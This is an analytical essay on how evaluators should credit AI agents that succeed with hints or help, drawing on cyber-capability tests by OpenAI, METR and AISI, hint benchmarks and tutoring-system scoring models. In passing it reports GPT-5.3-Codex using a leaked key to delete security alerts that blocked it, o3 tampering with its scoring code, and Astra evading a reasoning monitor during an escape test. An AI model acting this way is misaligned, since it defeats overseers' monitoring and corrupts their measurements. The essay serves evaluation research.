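Sometimes the test environment helps an agent by accident. In the HTTPS Oracle test, GPT-5.3-Codex found a password in logs that the test infrastructure was sending. In EDR Evasion, it found a key in a log and used the key to delete the alerts that had blocked it. OpenAI fixed both leaks and tested again. The model then solved HTTPS Oracle in the intended way but failed EDR Evasion. Without the fix, its EDR Evasion success would have counted in full, even though it depended on the leaked key.

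### What OpenAI tests now

GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 networks and was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three cybersecurity tests. OpenAI wasn't certain that the model was High, but treated it as High because it could no longer rule that out. OpenAI kept the same classification in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

OpenAI's Critical threshold excludes help by definition. Under *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that a model called Astra had reached this level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirmed in September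 that it had.

The Astra results no longer include tests on simulated networks with and without hints. Two of the public benchmarks that replaced the earlier tests give the agent a lot of information. ExploitGym supplies a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it, and ExploitBench supplies a description and the developers' fix. But each benchmark uses only one level of information, so the scores can't show how much the agent depends on it.

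OpenAI's experts also watched Astra search for unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system. They supervised for safety and checked the results, but they weren't allowed to offer knowledge or ideas or steer the work. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra learned from this request that its first result wasn't enough, but not how to proceed.

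OpenAI still compares runs with and without guidance in at least one test of a different ability. It asks Astra to escape from a restricted environment while a monitor reads its reasoning, and gives it step-by-step instructions in only some runs. Astra sometimes evaded the monitor even without the instructions, but it never evaded a monitor that could also see its actions.

### METR's treatment of repairable failures

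METR's 2024 guidelines are meant to measure what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work. Someone may fine-tune a stolen or openly released model, or build better tools for it, and a failure that a small change would remove is then poor protection. The guidelines divide failures into three groups:

- Spurious failures have a simple fix that would work on almost any task. They include refusals and giving up with most of the budget unspent.
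- Real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, have no obvious fix.
- Tradeoffs have an obvious fix on the task at hand, but it might cause trouble elsewhere. For example, an agent may abandon its plans too soon, but an agent that never abandoned a plan would waste time on bad ones.

Evaluators first try to reduce all failures on a set of practice tasks, whether the failures are spurious, real or involve a tradeoff. On the final tasks, they repair every spurious failure and leave the real ones alone. For failures that involve a tradeoff, they can either look for a fix on the practice tasks and accept any failures that remain, or repair each failure as it comes up in the final test.

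That second option can give an agent full credit for a success that depended on help. If an evaluator tells an agent to persist with a plan it was about to abandon, the instruction reveals that the plan is sound, but the success counts as if the agent had worked this out alone. Repairing a tool that can't display a certain web page is much less of a problem, because the agent still has to decide what to do with the page.

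The estimated success rate also depends on how evaluators handle runs interrupted by a spurious fault. METR allows them to count the run as a success, correct the fault and continue, or fix its cause and run the task again. Suppose that two of ten runs succeed, five fail for real reasons and three stop because of a spurious fault. Counting those three as successes gives a success rate of 50%. Rerunning them gives about 29% if they succeed as often as the other seven did. Counting them as successes is accurate only if the agent would certainly have finished. This is sensible for showing that a model is below a threshold even on generous assumptions, but it is a poor basis for claiming that the model has crossed one.

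OpenAI does something similar with refusals in its biology tests. On a set of questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63% when refusals counted as errors and 90% when they counted as successes. The threshold was 80%, so the choice changed the result. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores. By that method, Astra's score on OpenAI's questions would be

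63.3 / (100 − 26.7) ≈ 86%

This is still above the threshold, provided that the refused questions were no harder than the others. On the three other tests of this kind, the adjustment did not move Astra across the threshold.

Evaluators can also treat a request for help as a spurious failure. When the security company Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex, the model often stopped to ask for hints or gave up, although it had been instructed not to. Irregular told it to continue, whereas a tutoring system would have scored the same request as an error. The difference seems reasonable, since a model trained to assist people may ask out of habit, and a message to continue contains no part of the solution. But some of these requests presumably came when the model was stuck, and the final success rate doesn't show how often it had to be told to continue.

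METR's later evaluations rely mainly on unaided success rates. They estimate an agent's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. For gpt-5-thinking, the estimate was 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% interval from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes. METR also checked whether the model's failures were real, and was confident that they were on at least seven tasks that the model never completed. METR gave o3 a score of zero on runs where it tampered with the code that scored its work, which happened in 5 of 24 runs on one task.

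METR reaches a verdict by adding a safety margin instead of converting assisted successes into a probability. In August 2025, it judged that gpt-5-thinking was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, seriously mislead them about its abilities, or copy itself and operate independently. It expected the same to be true of a somewhat more capable model. This margin covers some of the improvement that further work on the model might bring, but METR also relied on OpenAI's statement that it knew of no technique that would drastically improve performance. METR's newer advice on best-of-n brings the measure closer to what a determined user could achieve.

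### Unaided runs on a 32-step network

AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that runs from first exploration to complete takeover. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI reports how many attempts reach the end and how many steps the average attempt completes. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes the first complete run by any model. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, gives results for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

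| Model | Complete runs | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not reported in the text |
| Mythos Preview, May version | 6 of 10 | Not reported in the text |

The April version of Mythos Preview looks different on the two measures. Its three complete runs account for 96 steps, so its seven incomplete runs averaged about 18, not much more than Opus 4.6's 16. Mythos Preview stood out because it sometimes finished, and a score based only on partial progress would have made the difference look smaller.

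However, a fairly small improvement per step can sharply raise the share of attempts that an agent completes. If it passes each step independently 90% of the time, it finishes all 32 steps in about 3% of attempts. At 96% per step it finishes in 27%, and at 98% in 52%. The average number of steps completed rises sooner, so it gives better early warning but is a worse measure of whether an agent can complete an attack today.

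Ten attempts is also a small sample. If the April and May versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable, a difference at least as large as that between three and six successes would still arise more than a third of the time. The result on Cooling Tower, AISI's other network, is more persuasive because the April version never completed it and the May version did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, also shows that a tester who never helps can miss useful evidence. The April version of the model got stuck in the office part of the network. AISI pointed out that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. A few runs that started beyond the office network would have given some direct evidence about that.

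AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own after someone had gained access. That starting access is a form of help, as is the absence of defenders and of any penalty for setting off alarms. AISI includes these conditions in its conclusion instead of discounting the success for them. It doesn't judge the results as a pass or fail against a formal threshold, so readers still have to decide whether what the agent did is dangerous enough to act on.

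### Missing a danger or announcing one too early

An evaluator judging a capability threshold can miss a real danger, so that a developer releases a model without the safeguards it needs, or announce a danger too early, which leads to unnecessary restrictions. How much weight an assisted success should get depends on which mistake is worse.

If missing a danger is m times as harmful as a false alarm, the evaluator should act whenever the probability of the danger is above 1 / (1 + m). This threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally harmful and 12.5% if missing a danger is seven times as harmful. In the invented example from the first section, a solver that fails once alone has an 11% chance of having the skill, and the chance rises to 17% if it then succeeds with an imposed hint. That rise would lead an evaluator with a 12.5% threshold to act, but not one with a 50% threshold.

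OpenAI came to require less evidence before treating a model as High. In April 2025, it placed o3 below High because the model had no unaided successes. In February 2026, it applied the safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex because the model might be High. Some observers wanted more caution sooner. XBOW (2025), an automated security testing company, called OpenAI's assessment of GPT-5's offensive abilities conservative. *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max*, a commentary, argued that if a model excels at every test, its developer should either find harder tests or treat the model as at least High.

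The hinted success on Online Retailer would have been relevant evidence if OpenAI had asked in August 2025 what it could rule out, since a model completed that network alone three months later. It would not have settled the question by itself, because OpenAI also required strong results in finding flaws and in working consistently. OpenAI kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High for lack of consistency, even though that model had completed Online Retailer unaided.

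Evaluators have good reasons to prefer early warnings. METR noted that if it had found serious risks in GPT-5, the best time to act on them would already have passed, because a model can be stolen or misused inside the company before its release. Abilities also improve quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and two later models exceeded that trend. At that rate, task length would almost triple in the seven months between success with solver code and unaided success on Online Retailer.

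False alarms also have drawbacks. People who defend networks use many of the same techniques as attackers, and OpenAI requires anyone who often uses the riskier functions of its High models to verify their identity. When OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, it paused any internal work on the model that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, and the warning turned out to be right.

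### Whether the user would supply the help

The case for giving no credit is strongest when nobody would be there to help. One danger OpenAI considers is that a model might attack a system without anyone's authorisation. Such an agent has no person to give it a plan, so its unaided success rate is the right measure. That rate is also the right measure when an attacker wants to run thousands of operations at once and can't supervise each one.

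A skilled attacker with a single target may be able to supply some of the help the agent had in testing. OpenAI notes that in most current research that uses agents to study software flaws, a person directs the work, points the agent at familiar parts of the software and keeps it away from dead ends. If an attacker could write a plan as good as OpenAI's rough one, the score with hints needs no discount as an estimate of what that attacker and the agent can do together. The attacker might also have part of the solver code, because the web shop in Online Retailer had a documented flaw and attackers often share code for such flaws. They are less likely to have the memory addresses in Binary Exploitation, since someone would usually have to analyse the program first to find them.

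Anyone can retrain an openly released model, which is a way of helping it before the task begins. For its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI therefore trained a version on hacking competitions to see how far a malicious user might get. None of the models it tested completed any of the five networks, even with hints. OpenAI counted the retrained version's results in full because it assumed a real attacker would do the same retraining.

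An assisted run alone can't show how much a model helps a person. Pattern Labs, a security company that tested o3 for OpenAI, judged that the model would be of only limited use to a moderately skilled attacker. Someone who can write a good plan for an attack might also be able to finish it without the agent. To find out what the agent adds, an evaluator has to compare people who use it with similar people who don't.

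## Hint experiments and the least help an agent needs

Someone who plans to work alongside an agent wants to know how much help it needs to succeed reliably. An evaluator can measure this by fixing a target success rate and finding the smallest amount of help that reaches it. The evaluator then doesn't have to decide how much to discount a success for the help given. However, the method works best if an agent that succeeds with a little help also succeeds with more, which isn't always true.

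### The shortest sufficient start

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested agents that answer hard research questions by searching the web. Each task in their benchmark comes with a known solution, recorded as a sequence of actions and results. The evaluator gives the agent the first part of this sequence and lets it continue from there. The minimum hint rate is

λ_min = the smallest λ for which P(success | first λ of the solution) ≥ 0.9

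where λ is a fraction between 0 (no help) and 1 (the whole solution).

Suppose a solution has 20 steps, and an agent succeeds in 5% of runs without hints, 40% when given the first two steps, 70% with the first four and 92% with the first six. If the evaluator tries only these hint lengths, the agent's minimum hint rate for a 90% success target is 6/20, or 0.3. For a 50% target, it is 4/20, or 0.2.

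Chen and colleagues ran this test on 50 very hard tasks. The table shows three of the nine agents they evaluated, with results on 500 easier tasks for comparison.

| Agent | Unaided success, 50 hard tasks | Average minimum hint rate | Unaided success, 500 easier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFounder-30B | 4% | 0.22 | 60.1% |
| WebSailor-V2-30B | 2% | 0.28 | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-671B | 4% | 0.35 | 65.8% |

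Unaided success hardly separates the agents on the hard tasks, where 4% is two tasks and 2% is one. The minimum hint rate does separate them, but it ranks them in the opposite order to their unaided success on the easier tasks. Across all nine agents, however, those that needed shorter hints tended to succeed more often on the easier tasks (rank correlation 0.87). The measure therefore seems to reflect ability broadly, but it's a doubtful basis for choosing between agents of similar strength. Chen and colleagues call it a measure of latent capability, but they did not test whether agents with low rates were closer to solving the hard tasks alone.

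The minimum hint rate also doesn't show how often an agent succeeds with less help. Two agents might both need a tenth of the solution to succeed at least 90% of the time, giving each a rate of 0.1, even though one succeeds 85% of the time alone and the other never does.

The rate also depends on where the hard part of the solution falls. If an agent lacks one idea in a 20-step solution, the rate is 0.05 when that idea comes in step 1 and 0.9 when it comes in step 18, although the agent lacks just as much in both cases.

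Chance adds a further error. Chen and colleagues used ten runs to judge whether an agent had reached 90%, so nine successes were enough. They don't state how they searched for the smallest fraction. Suppose an evaluator starts with short hints and stops at the first length that passes. If the agent's true success rate is 70% at each of five lengths, at least one will pass by luck 55% of the time, and the evaluator will report a minimum that is too small. Repeating the test at the chosen length with fresh runs would usually expose the mistake.

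### More involvement from the user

Feng and colleagues proposed a similar search in which a user takes a larger role until the agent reaches a target pass rate, T. They have not run it. The user can have five roles:

- An observer watches and can only switch the agent off.
- An approver signs off on important actions and supplies things like passwords.
- A consultant also gives feedback and direction.
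- A collaborator shares the planning and the work.
- An operator makes the plans and asks the agent for support.

The evaluator starts with an observer and moves down the list:

autonomy level = the least involved role for which the pass rate ≥ T

If T is 80% and the agent passes 40% of tasks with an observer, 60% with an approver and 85% with a consultant, its level is "user as a consultant".

The result depends on the user as well as the agent. A user who knows the solution can give away much of it in a few words of feedback. Even a user who only approves or rejects actions can steer an agent to the answer by rejecting every wrong one, much as DeepMind's experts did by choosing among proposed actions. An evaluator would have to hold the user's knowledge constant to compare two agents.

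Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is partly a design decision. A developer can make a capable agent consult its user before every step, and the agent might then get a low autonomy level for reasons unrelated to what it could do alone. Still, the proposal draws attention to a risk that a test without help can miss. An agent that can earn its own revenue as soon as a user clicks "approve" is about as dangerous as one that needs no approval.

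### Counting rounds of feedback

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AgencyBench*, did run a test of this general kind, with rounds of feedback as the unit of help. They gave nine models 138 tasks, such as building a board game, grouped into 32 scenarios. An agent passes a task if its work meets at least 60% of a list of criteria. If it falls short, another language model plays the user and tells the agent which criteria it missed and why. Their measure of autonomy is

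average attempts = total attempts used / number of tasks

An agent that passes three of five tasks at once and uses a second attempt on the other two averages 7/5, or 1.4.

This average doesn't show whether the second attempts worked. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both averaged 1.46, but when Li and colleagues raised the limit from one round to two, GPT-5.2's pass rate rose from 28.1% to 53.1% and Gemini's rose from 28.1% to 37.5%. DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed at 9.4%. The reported percentages are all multiples of 1/32, so they seem to be counts out of 32 scenarios. If so, GPT-5.2 went from 9 passes to 17, and the 300% improvement reported for Kimi K2 Thinking was a change from 2 to 8.

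It's unclear whether the lower of the two figures is an unassisted score. Li and colleagues describe it as allowing up to one round of feedback, but their average starts at 1, which suggests they count the first attempt as a round. They call the two figures Pass@1 and Pass@2, although the second attempt isn't independent of the first in the way that pass@k normally requires.

Some agents might have passed on a second try without feedback. The feedback is also generous. An agent that met five of ten criteria receives a list of the five it missed, and it passes if it fixes any one of them without breaking anything else.

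### When more help makes an agent do worse

A minimum is easiest to interpret if success never falls as help increases. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hint Tuning*, found many exceptions in competition mathematics. They worked with two small language models, one of which reasons at length before it answers. They split its reasoning into parts and gave the other model the first part, then the first two, and so on. Their minimum effective hint is

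K* = the smallest k for which the model answers correctly after the first k parts

The model solved between 36% and 50% of problems with no hint, and short hints let it solve many more. But only 25–32% of problems stayed solved as the hints grew longer. On the rest, the model could succeed with a short hint and fail with a longer one.

Fan and colleagues suggest that the extra parts sometimes distract the model. Their way of splitting the reasoning may contribute. They started a new part wherever the first model had written words such as "wait" or "hold on", which often introduce a correction, so a hint can end with a mistake that the next part would have fixed.

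Chance could also explain some of the reversals, since it isn't clear how many answers at each hint length the 25–32% is based on. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving a problem at each of ten hint lengths and gets one try at each. After its first success, it will succeed at every longer length only about 39% of the time, even though hint length has no effect. The study also tested a small model on mathematics problems, not an agent carrying out a long task.

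*InnovatorBench* tests agents on 20 AI research tasks, scored so that a simple baseline gets near 0 and the reference solution near 80. The table shows how Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, scored with and without the reference solution as a hint.

| Task type | Score without the solution | Score with the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Data construction | 25.5 | 15.2 |
| Data filtering | 30.9 | 16.9 |
| Data augmentation | 22.7 | 1.0 |
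| Loss design | 13.0 | 22.7 |
| Reward design | 11.6 | 15.1 |
| Scaffold construction | 36.6 | 21.0 |
| Weighted average | 24.0 | 13.9 |

The solution helped with loss design and reward design, where the hard part is finding a method that works. In the three types of data task, the agent had reasonable methods of its own, but when given the solution it tried to reproduce it exactly, and small errors in its training and inference scripts ruined the result. An agent that codes better might benefit from the solution in all six types of task.

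Each type has only three or four tasks on average, so the individual rows are uncertain. The benchmark is also designed to deduct points when an agent opens the hint, and it isn't clear whether the hinted scores include that deduction. If they do, some of the drop comes from the scoring, and the two increases are underestimates.

Guidance also seemed to lower some models' scores on Cybench, though the guided agents there worked under different step limits.

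If success can fall as help increases, the answer depends on how the evaluator searches. Take an invented agent with these success rates:

| Share of the solution given | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 10% | 92% | 60% | 80% | 100% |

An evaluator with a 90% target who starts from no help and works upwards will report a minimum of 25%. One who starts at 50% will see the agent fail, try only longer hints, and report 100%. Feng and colleagues suggest saving money by starting at a guessed level and adding help after a failure, which can overstate the minimum in the same way.

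Although the correct minimum is 25% of the solution, the agent can still fail when a user supplies that much or more. Given half the solution, it would fail 40% of the time.

Because of these reversals, evaluators can't safely assume, as they often do, that an agent's score with help is an upper limit on its score without help. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 22.7 on data augmentation without help, but an evaluator who tested it only with the solution would have concluded that it could barely beat the baseline. Failure with help is therefore weak evidence that an agent would fail alone, unless the evaluator has checked that the help was usable. It is safer to report the success rate at every level of help tested, including none.

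### One page of advice in Memphis

Comparing an agent's results with and without one fixed hint doesn't require finding the least help the agent needs. In the *Memphis* lamp simulation, Ahmed and Khalil ran Sol once with the hint and once without it in each of five versions of the city. The 95% interval for Sol's average is 7.4 to 11.2 lamps with the hint and 0.0 to 2.6 without it.

Ahmed and Khalil had made the same comparison on two earlier versions of the simulator. Sol delivered more lamps with the hint in all 15 pairs of trials, by an average of 8.5 (interval 6.9 to 10.1). That is strong evidence that the hint helped Sol in these five cities, but weaker evidence about other cities, because all 15 pairs used the same five and they set no cities aside for a final check.

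Single trials can be misleading. Claude Opus 5.5 had three trials per city under each condition, and differences between trials in the same city accounted for 88% of the variance in its results without the hint. An evaluator who ran Opus only once per city could easily have got a quite different estimate of the hint's effect.

It is harder to tell from these trials what Sol lacked. The page gives local facts, such as where to buy parts and which electrician will wire them. It also gives advice based on earlier managers' mistakes. Without it, Sol failed in different ways:

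- In two cities, it judged the stands too expensive and improvised supports that were too low.
- In two others, it relied on ready-made light strips and stopped looking when the first shops ran out.
- In the fifth, it ordered the wiring so late that two finished lamps were two minutes from the client's door at the deadline.

Local facts would help most with finding lights, and advice would help most with the decision to buy stands. Because the page contains both, the experiment can't separate missing information from poor judgement. The difference matters because a person new to Cairo would also lack the information. Testing two shorter hints, one with only addresses and one with only advice, would help tell the two apart.

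The page seems not to have given Opus the help it needed. In 22 of its 27 trials that fell short of nine lamps, the main constraint was the number of stands it had bought. It usually searched two or three districts and never sent a worker to the districts that had more stands. The page warns that stands are scarce but doesn't mention where else to look. A small gain from a hint can therefore mean that the hint addressed the wrong weakness, not that no hint would help the agent.

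*Memphis* also has no control hint, so a page from "a previous project manager" might have made Sol plan more carefully whatever it contained. That effect probably explains little of the eight-lamp gain, since a general reminder changed models' success by only a few per cent in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*.

Errors in the simulator may have inflated the hinted score somewhat. The simulated technicians who wired the lamps kept all 20 of their promised times, while the real ones in Cairo missed three of five. Ahmed and Khalil estimate that realistic delays of 30 to 60 minutes would lower the hinted score by about 0.04 lamps per trial, and that two-hour delays on the day of collection would lower it by 1.2 to 2.3 lamps. These estimates ignore any lamps after the ninth, but the gap would remain large either way.

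The more basic limit is that Sol has never done the real job with the hint. It managed two real workers in Cairo over five shifts without the hint, and they built two lamps. Ahmed and Khalil have no evidence that simulator scores predict results with real workers.

### A control hint for visual puzzles

*Visual Cipher Bench* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did use a control. It has 40 puzzles, each drawn in one to three black-and-white pictures. For each puzzle, the agent has an hour to work out what the task is and submit one answer. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 26.7%.

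Hong and colleagues wrote two hints for each of ten of the puzzles. The rule hint states how the puzzle works, while the control hint only describes what is in the pictures and how to represent it. In one puzzle, letters move around a ring of numbered counters. The control hint explains that the counters stay in place while the letters move. The rule hint explains how each counter changes, which letters then move and where, and when to stop.

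The control is needed because a rule hint can help in ways other than supplying the rule. The extra text may prompt the agent to work more carefully, and the hint often makes the pictures easier to interpret. If both hints raised scores equally, the rule itself would have contributed nothing.

Three models attempted each puzzle three times under each of four conditions, which makes 90 attempts per condition. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of successes.

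| Puzzle type | Attempts per condition | No hint | Control hint | Rule hint | Both hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial manipulation | 18 | 7 | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Logic and planning | 27 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Finding a rule from examples | 27 | 0 | 1 | 23 | 24 |
| Recognising a code or wordplay | 18 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| All | 90 | 11 (12.2%) | 15 (16.7%) | 46 (51.1%) | 52 (57.8%) |

The rule hint added 35 successes, while the control hint added only four, which could be chance. So most of the gain came from the rule, not from the extra text or the description of the pictures. The control is imperfect because the rule hints are usually longer and more detailed, but length alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

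The results also show which ability was missing. On puzzles that require finding a rule from examples, the models almost always failed alone but usually succeeded once they had the rule, so they could apply it but hadn't discovered it. On logic puzzles, they failed 21 of 27 attempts even with the rule, so they also had trouble applying it.

Models also differ in which ability they lack. With the rule hint, Astra's success rate rose from 23.3% to 70.0% and Sol's from 13.3% to 66.7%, but the rate for GPT-6 Luna, a weaker model, rose only from zero to 16.7%.

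Hong and colleagues also read some of the failed attempts. Agents often settled on a rule that fitted some of the examples and submitted an answer without checking the others. In successful attempts, agents wrote down several possible rules and tested each against every example. The apparent inability to discover rules may therefore be partly a failure to check them. A third hint, only to test the rule on all the examples, would help to distinguish the two without revealing anything about the puzzle.

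A hinted success reveals more about unaided ability for some types of puzzle than for others. By the same reasoning as for CyberGym, if a model solves a spatial puzzle with the rule hint, the chance that it would also solve it alone is at most 7/11, or 64%. For puzzles that require finding a rule, the observed figure is zero. An evaluator using paired runs like these to estimate how much to discount hinted successes would need a separate discount for each type of puzzle.

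These estimates are rough because they come from so few puzzles. The jump from 0 to 23 successes depends on just three puzzles, and nine attempts at the same puzzle provide much less information than attempts at nine different ones.

### Facts the agent could have found itself

Some hints supply a fact that the agent was supposed to look for. In the simulated office of Fu and colleagues' *The Agent's First Day*, the instructions omit information the agent needs, such as a password or a manual, so the agent has to search the files or ask simulated colleagues. If an evaluator gives the agent the password, a success shows that it can use the password, but not that it would have noticed the password was missing or known whom to ask.

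A request for a hint usually counts against a student in a tutoring system, but in the simulated office, asking a colleague is part of the job, and an agent that guesses instead is doing it badly. The colleague's answer is no more assistance than a web page the agent finds by searching. An evaluator needs to decide in advance which people and documents belong to the task, and count only help from outside it as assistance.

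A control hint could separate two reasons for failing at tasks with incomplete instructions. The evaluator could tell the agent that facts are missing without supplying any of them. If the agent then succeeds, its main weakness was failing to realise that it had to ask. If it still fails but succeeds when given the facts, it probably had trouble finding them.

The choice of score matters as well. Fu and colleagues divide each task into checkpoints and average the share that the agent completes:

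score = (1/N) × the sum over N tasks of (checkpoints completed / checkpoints in the task)

An agent that completes three of four checkpoints on one task and one of five on another gets a checkpoint score of (0.75 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.475, although it finished neither task. Over 50 scenarios of two to six tasks each, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 both finished 23% of their tasks, but their checkpoint scores were 0.49 and 0.59. A hint could raise an agent's checkpoint score by the same 0.10 without helping it finish any more tasks.

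A hint can also raise the score directly if obtaining the missing fact is a checkpoint. The evaluator should leave such checkpoints out of the comparison, or the agent will get credit for finding a fact it was given.

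## What the rules assume, and how their answers differ

Two scoring rules can give very different figures for the same agent because they estimate different things. For example, Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) estimates whether a student has learned a skill, while Google DeepMind's formula estimates how often an agent would finish a task alone. The last row of the table is a procedure for measuring directly how much to discount an assisted attempt, which no evaluator appears to have tried on agents.

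| Rule | What it estimates | Who chooses the help | Can ability change? | Price of help | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BKT, hint request scored as an error | Probability that the student has learned the skill | Student | Yes, upwards only | Set by hand | Answer sequences from many students |
| BKT with separate parameters for help | The same | Mostly the student | Yes, upwards only | Fitted | The same, with many helped attempts per skill |
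| Performance factors analysis with a count for help | Chance that the next answer is right | Tutor, at random | Yes | Fitted | Thousands of answers |
| ASSISTments next-problem rates | Chance that the next problem is right | Student | Not modelled | Fitted | Thousands of pairs of problems |
| ASSISTments partial credit | A score for each problem | Student | Not modelled | Set by hand | Counts of hints and attempts |
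| Duolingo weights with a hint-taking trait | Ability relative to other learners | Learner | No | Set by hand, then compared for fit | Thousands of learners on shared sentences |
| DeepMind's milestones | Chance of completing the task | Evaluator | No | None | Repeated runs from each milestone |
| DeepMind's expert selection | Chance of completing the task alone | Expert | No | Set by formula | A few guided runs |
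| Cyber benchmarks with levels of help | Success rate at each level | Evaluator | No | None | Runs of every task at every level |
| OpenAI's thresholds | Whether the model needs safeguards | Evaluator | No | Set by hand: no credit | Mainly unaided runs |
| METR's repairs | Success rate after simple fixes | Evaluator | No | Set by hand: full credit | Practice tasks and final tasks |
| Minimum hint rate | Least help that reaches a target | Evaluator | No | None | A known solution and runs at several hint lengths |
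| Calibrated help effect | Unaided success rate on harder tasks | Evaluator, at random | No | Fitted | Runs with and without help on easier tasks |

Of the rules already in use, only those from tutoring systems use discounts fitted to data. Most of those discounts describe help that students asked for, so they combine the effect of the hint with what the request suggests about the student's ability. The discount from the physics tutor that supplied steps at random avoids this problem, but it mainly measures how much students learned from being told the steps.

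### Students and agents as test takers

Students remember hints, so a researcher has to compare helped and unhelped performance on different problems or with different students. With an AI agent, an evaluator can instead clear its memory, restore its files and run the same task again without the hint.

*Puzzling-Bench* (2026) made this kind of comparison on human-written puzzles, 40 of which came with hints. Removing the hints lowered accuracy on those 40 by 10.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 15.0 points for Claude Opus 5.5. Another 215 puzzles had no hints, so the models saw identical text both times. Accuracy on these changed by at most 1.4 points, but 9 to 13 puzzles flipped in each direction between right and wrong. At that rate, about two of the 40 hinted puzzles would flip each way by chance. Sol's net loss of about four puzzles is therefore only moderately strong evidence that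 the hints helped, while Opus's loss of six is stronger evidence.

A model's weights stay fixed between runs, so its unassisted ability stays the same unless it keeps a memory or its developer changes it. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) separates changes in ability during a test from changes between tests. An agent's ability can change during a test even with fixed weights, because it can use a hint it reads at one step at every later step. The evaluator should therefore treat everything after the hint as assisted.

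Changes to a model between tests can also make it worse. Truong and colleagues show GPT-3.5's score on a scale where higher means safer rising from −0.63 in January 2023 to 0.99 in June, then dropping to 0.02 in November. An evaluator who measures how much a hint helps one version of a model should measure it again on the next, even if the developer keeps the same name.

Resetting an agent also can't remove what it learned in training. If the solution to a task was in its training data, the agent has had help that doesn't appear in any log.

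Most help for agents is imposed. In *InquiTree* (2026), which tests agents on scientific inquiry, each invalid action triggers the next of four hints. The fourth names the intended action, so no agent gets stuck for good. Getting past a step is therefore hardly evidence of ability, but the number of hints the agent needed is. *InquiTree* uses a language model to measure how close each hint's meaning is to the target action, and orders the hints by that closeness. This is reasonable, but it doesn't guarantee that each hint helps more than the last.

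Telling agents how many points they lose by asking for help may change how often they ask. Bolsinova and colleagues give the same warning about learners who know the scoring rule. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) found that when seven models were told what score to expect from consulting an expert, introducing a small score penalty made them ask more often, by 0.7 to 12.0 percentage points.

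This affects how informative a request is. In the earlier invented example, solvers with the skill ask 20% of the time and those without it 60%, so a request has a likelihood ratio of 0.33. If a penalty for help raises both figures by 12 points, the ratio becomes 0.32 / 0.72 = 0.44, and a request is weaker evidence that the solver lacks the skill. An evaluator should measure the penalty for help under the same instructions the agent will get in the final test.

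Tutoring systems have thousands of students, whereas evaluators usually have a few models and can run each many times. The published Cybench results, for example, cover eight models and 40 tasks. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 conditions and found that methods fast enough for large benchmarks can give unreliable task estimates and rankings when there are few models. More runs of one model make its success rates more precise but don't show how another model would respond to a hint. The advice in Ahmed and Khalil's lamp simulation helped Sol far more than Opus, a difference that more runs of Sol alone would not have revealed.

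### Bayesian knowledge tracing without learning

For an agent without memory, BKT's learning probability should be zero, so each result simply multiplies the odds by a fixed ratio. After s successes and f failures,

log-odds of the skill = ln(L / (1 − L)) + s × ln((1 − S) / G) + f × ln(S / (1 − G))

where L, G and S are the probabilities of initial knowledge, a guess and a slip. The order of the results no longer matters, and BKT has become a way of counting successes and failures. With the values from the earlier example (L = 0.4, G = 0.2, S = 0.1), the formula is

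log-odds of the skill = −0.41 + 1.50s − 2.08f

This has the same form as performance factors analysis, with a starting value and a weight for each count. If the hinted guess and slip probabilities are 0.6 and 0.05, as before, a success with an imposed hint adds 0.46.

BKT still assumes the agent either has the skill or lacks it. In this example, one failure cancels about 1.4 successes. Over many runs, the estimated probability that the agent has the skill approaches 1 if it succeeds on more than 58% of them and 0 if it succeeds on fewer, so the predicted success rate ends up close to either 0.9 or 0.2. If an agent succeeds on 10 of 20 runs, the predicted rate is 0.20, although the observed rate is 0.50.

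The plain share of successes is a better estimate for such an agent. With only a few runs, the evaluator can add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so that three successes in three runs give an estimate of 4/5 instead of 1.

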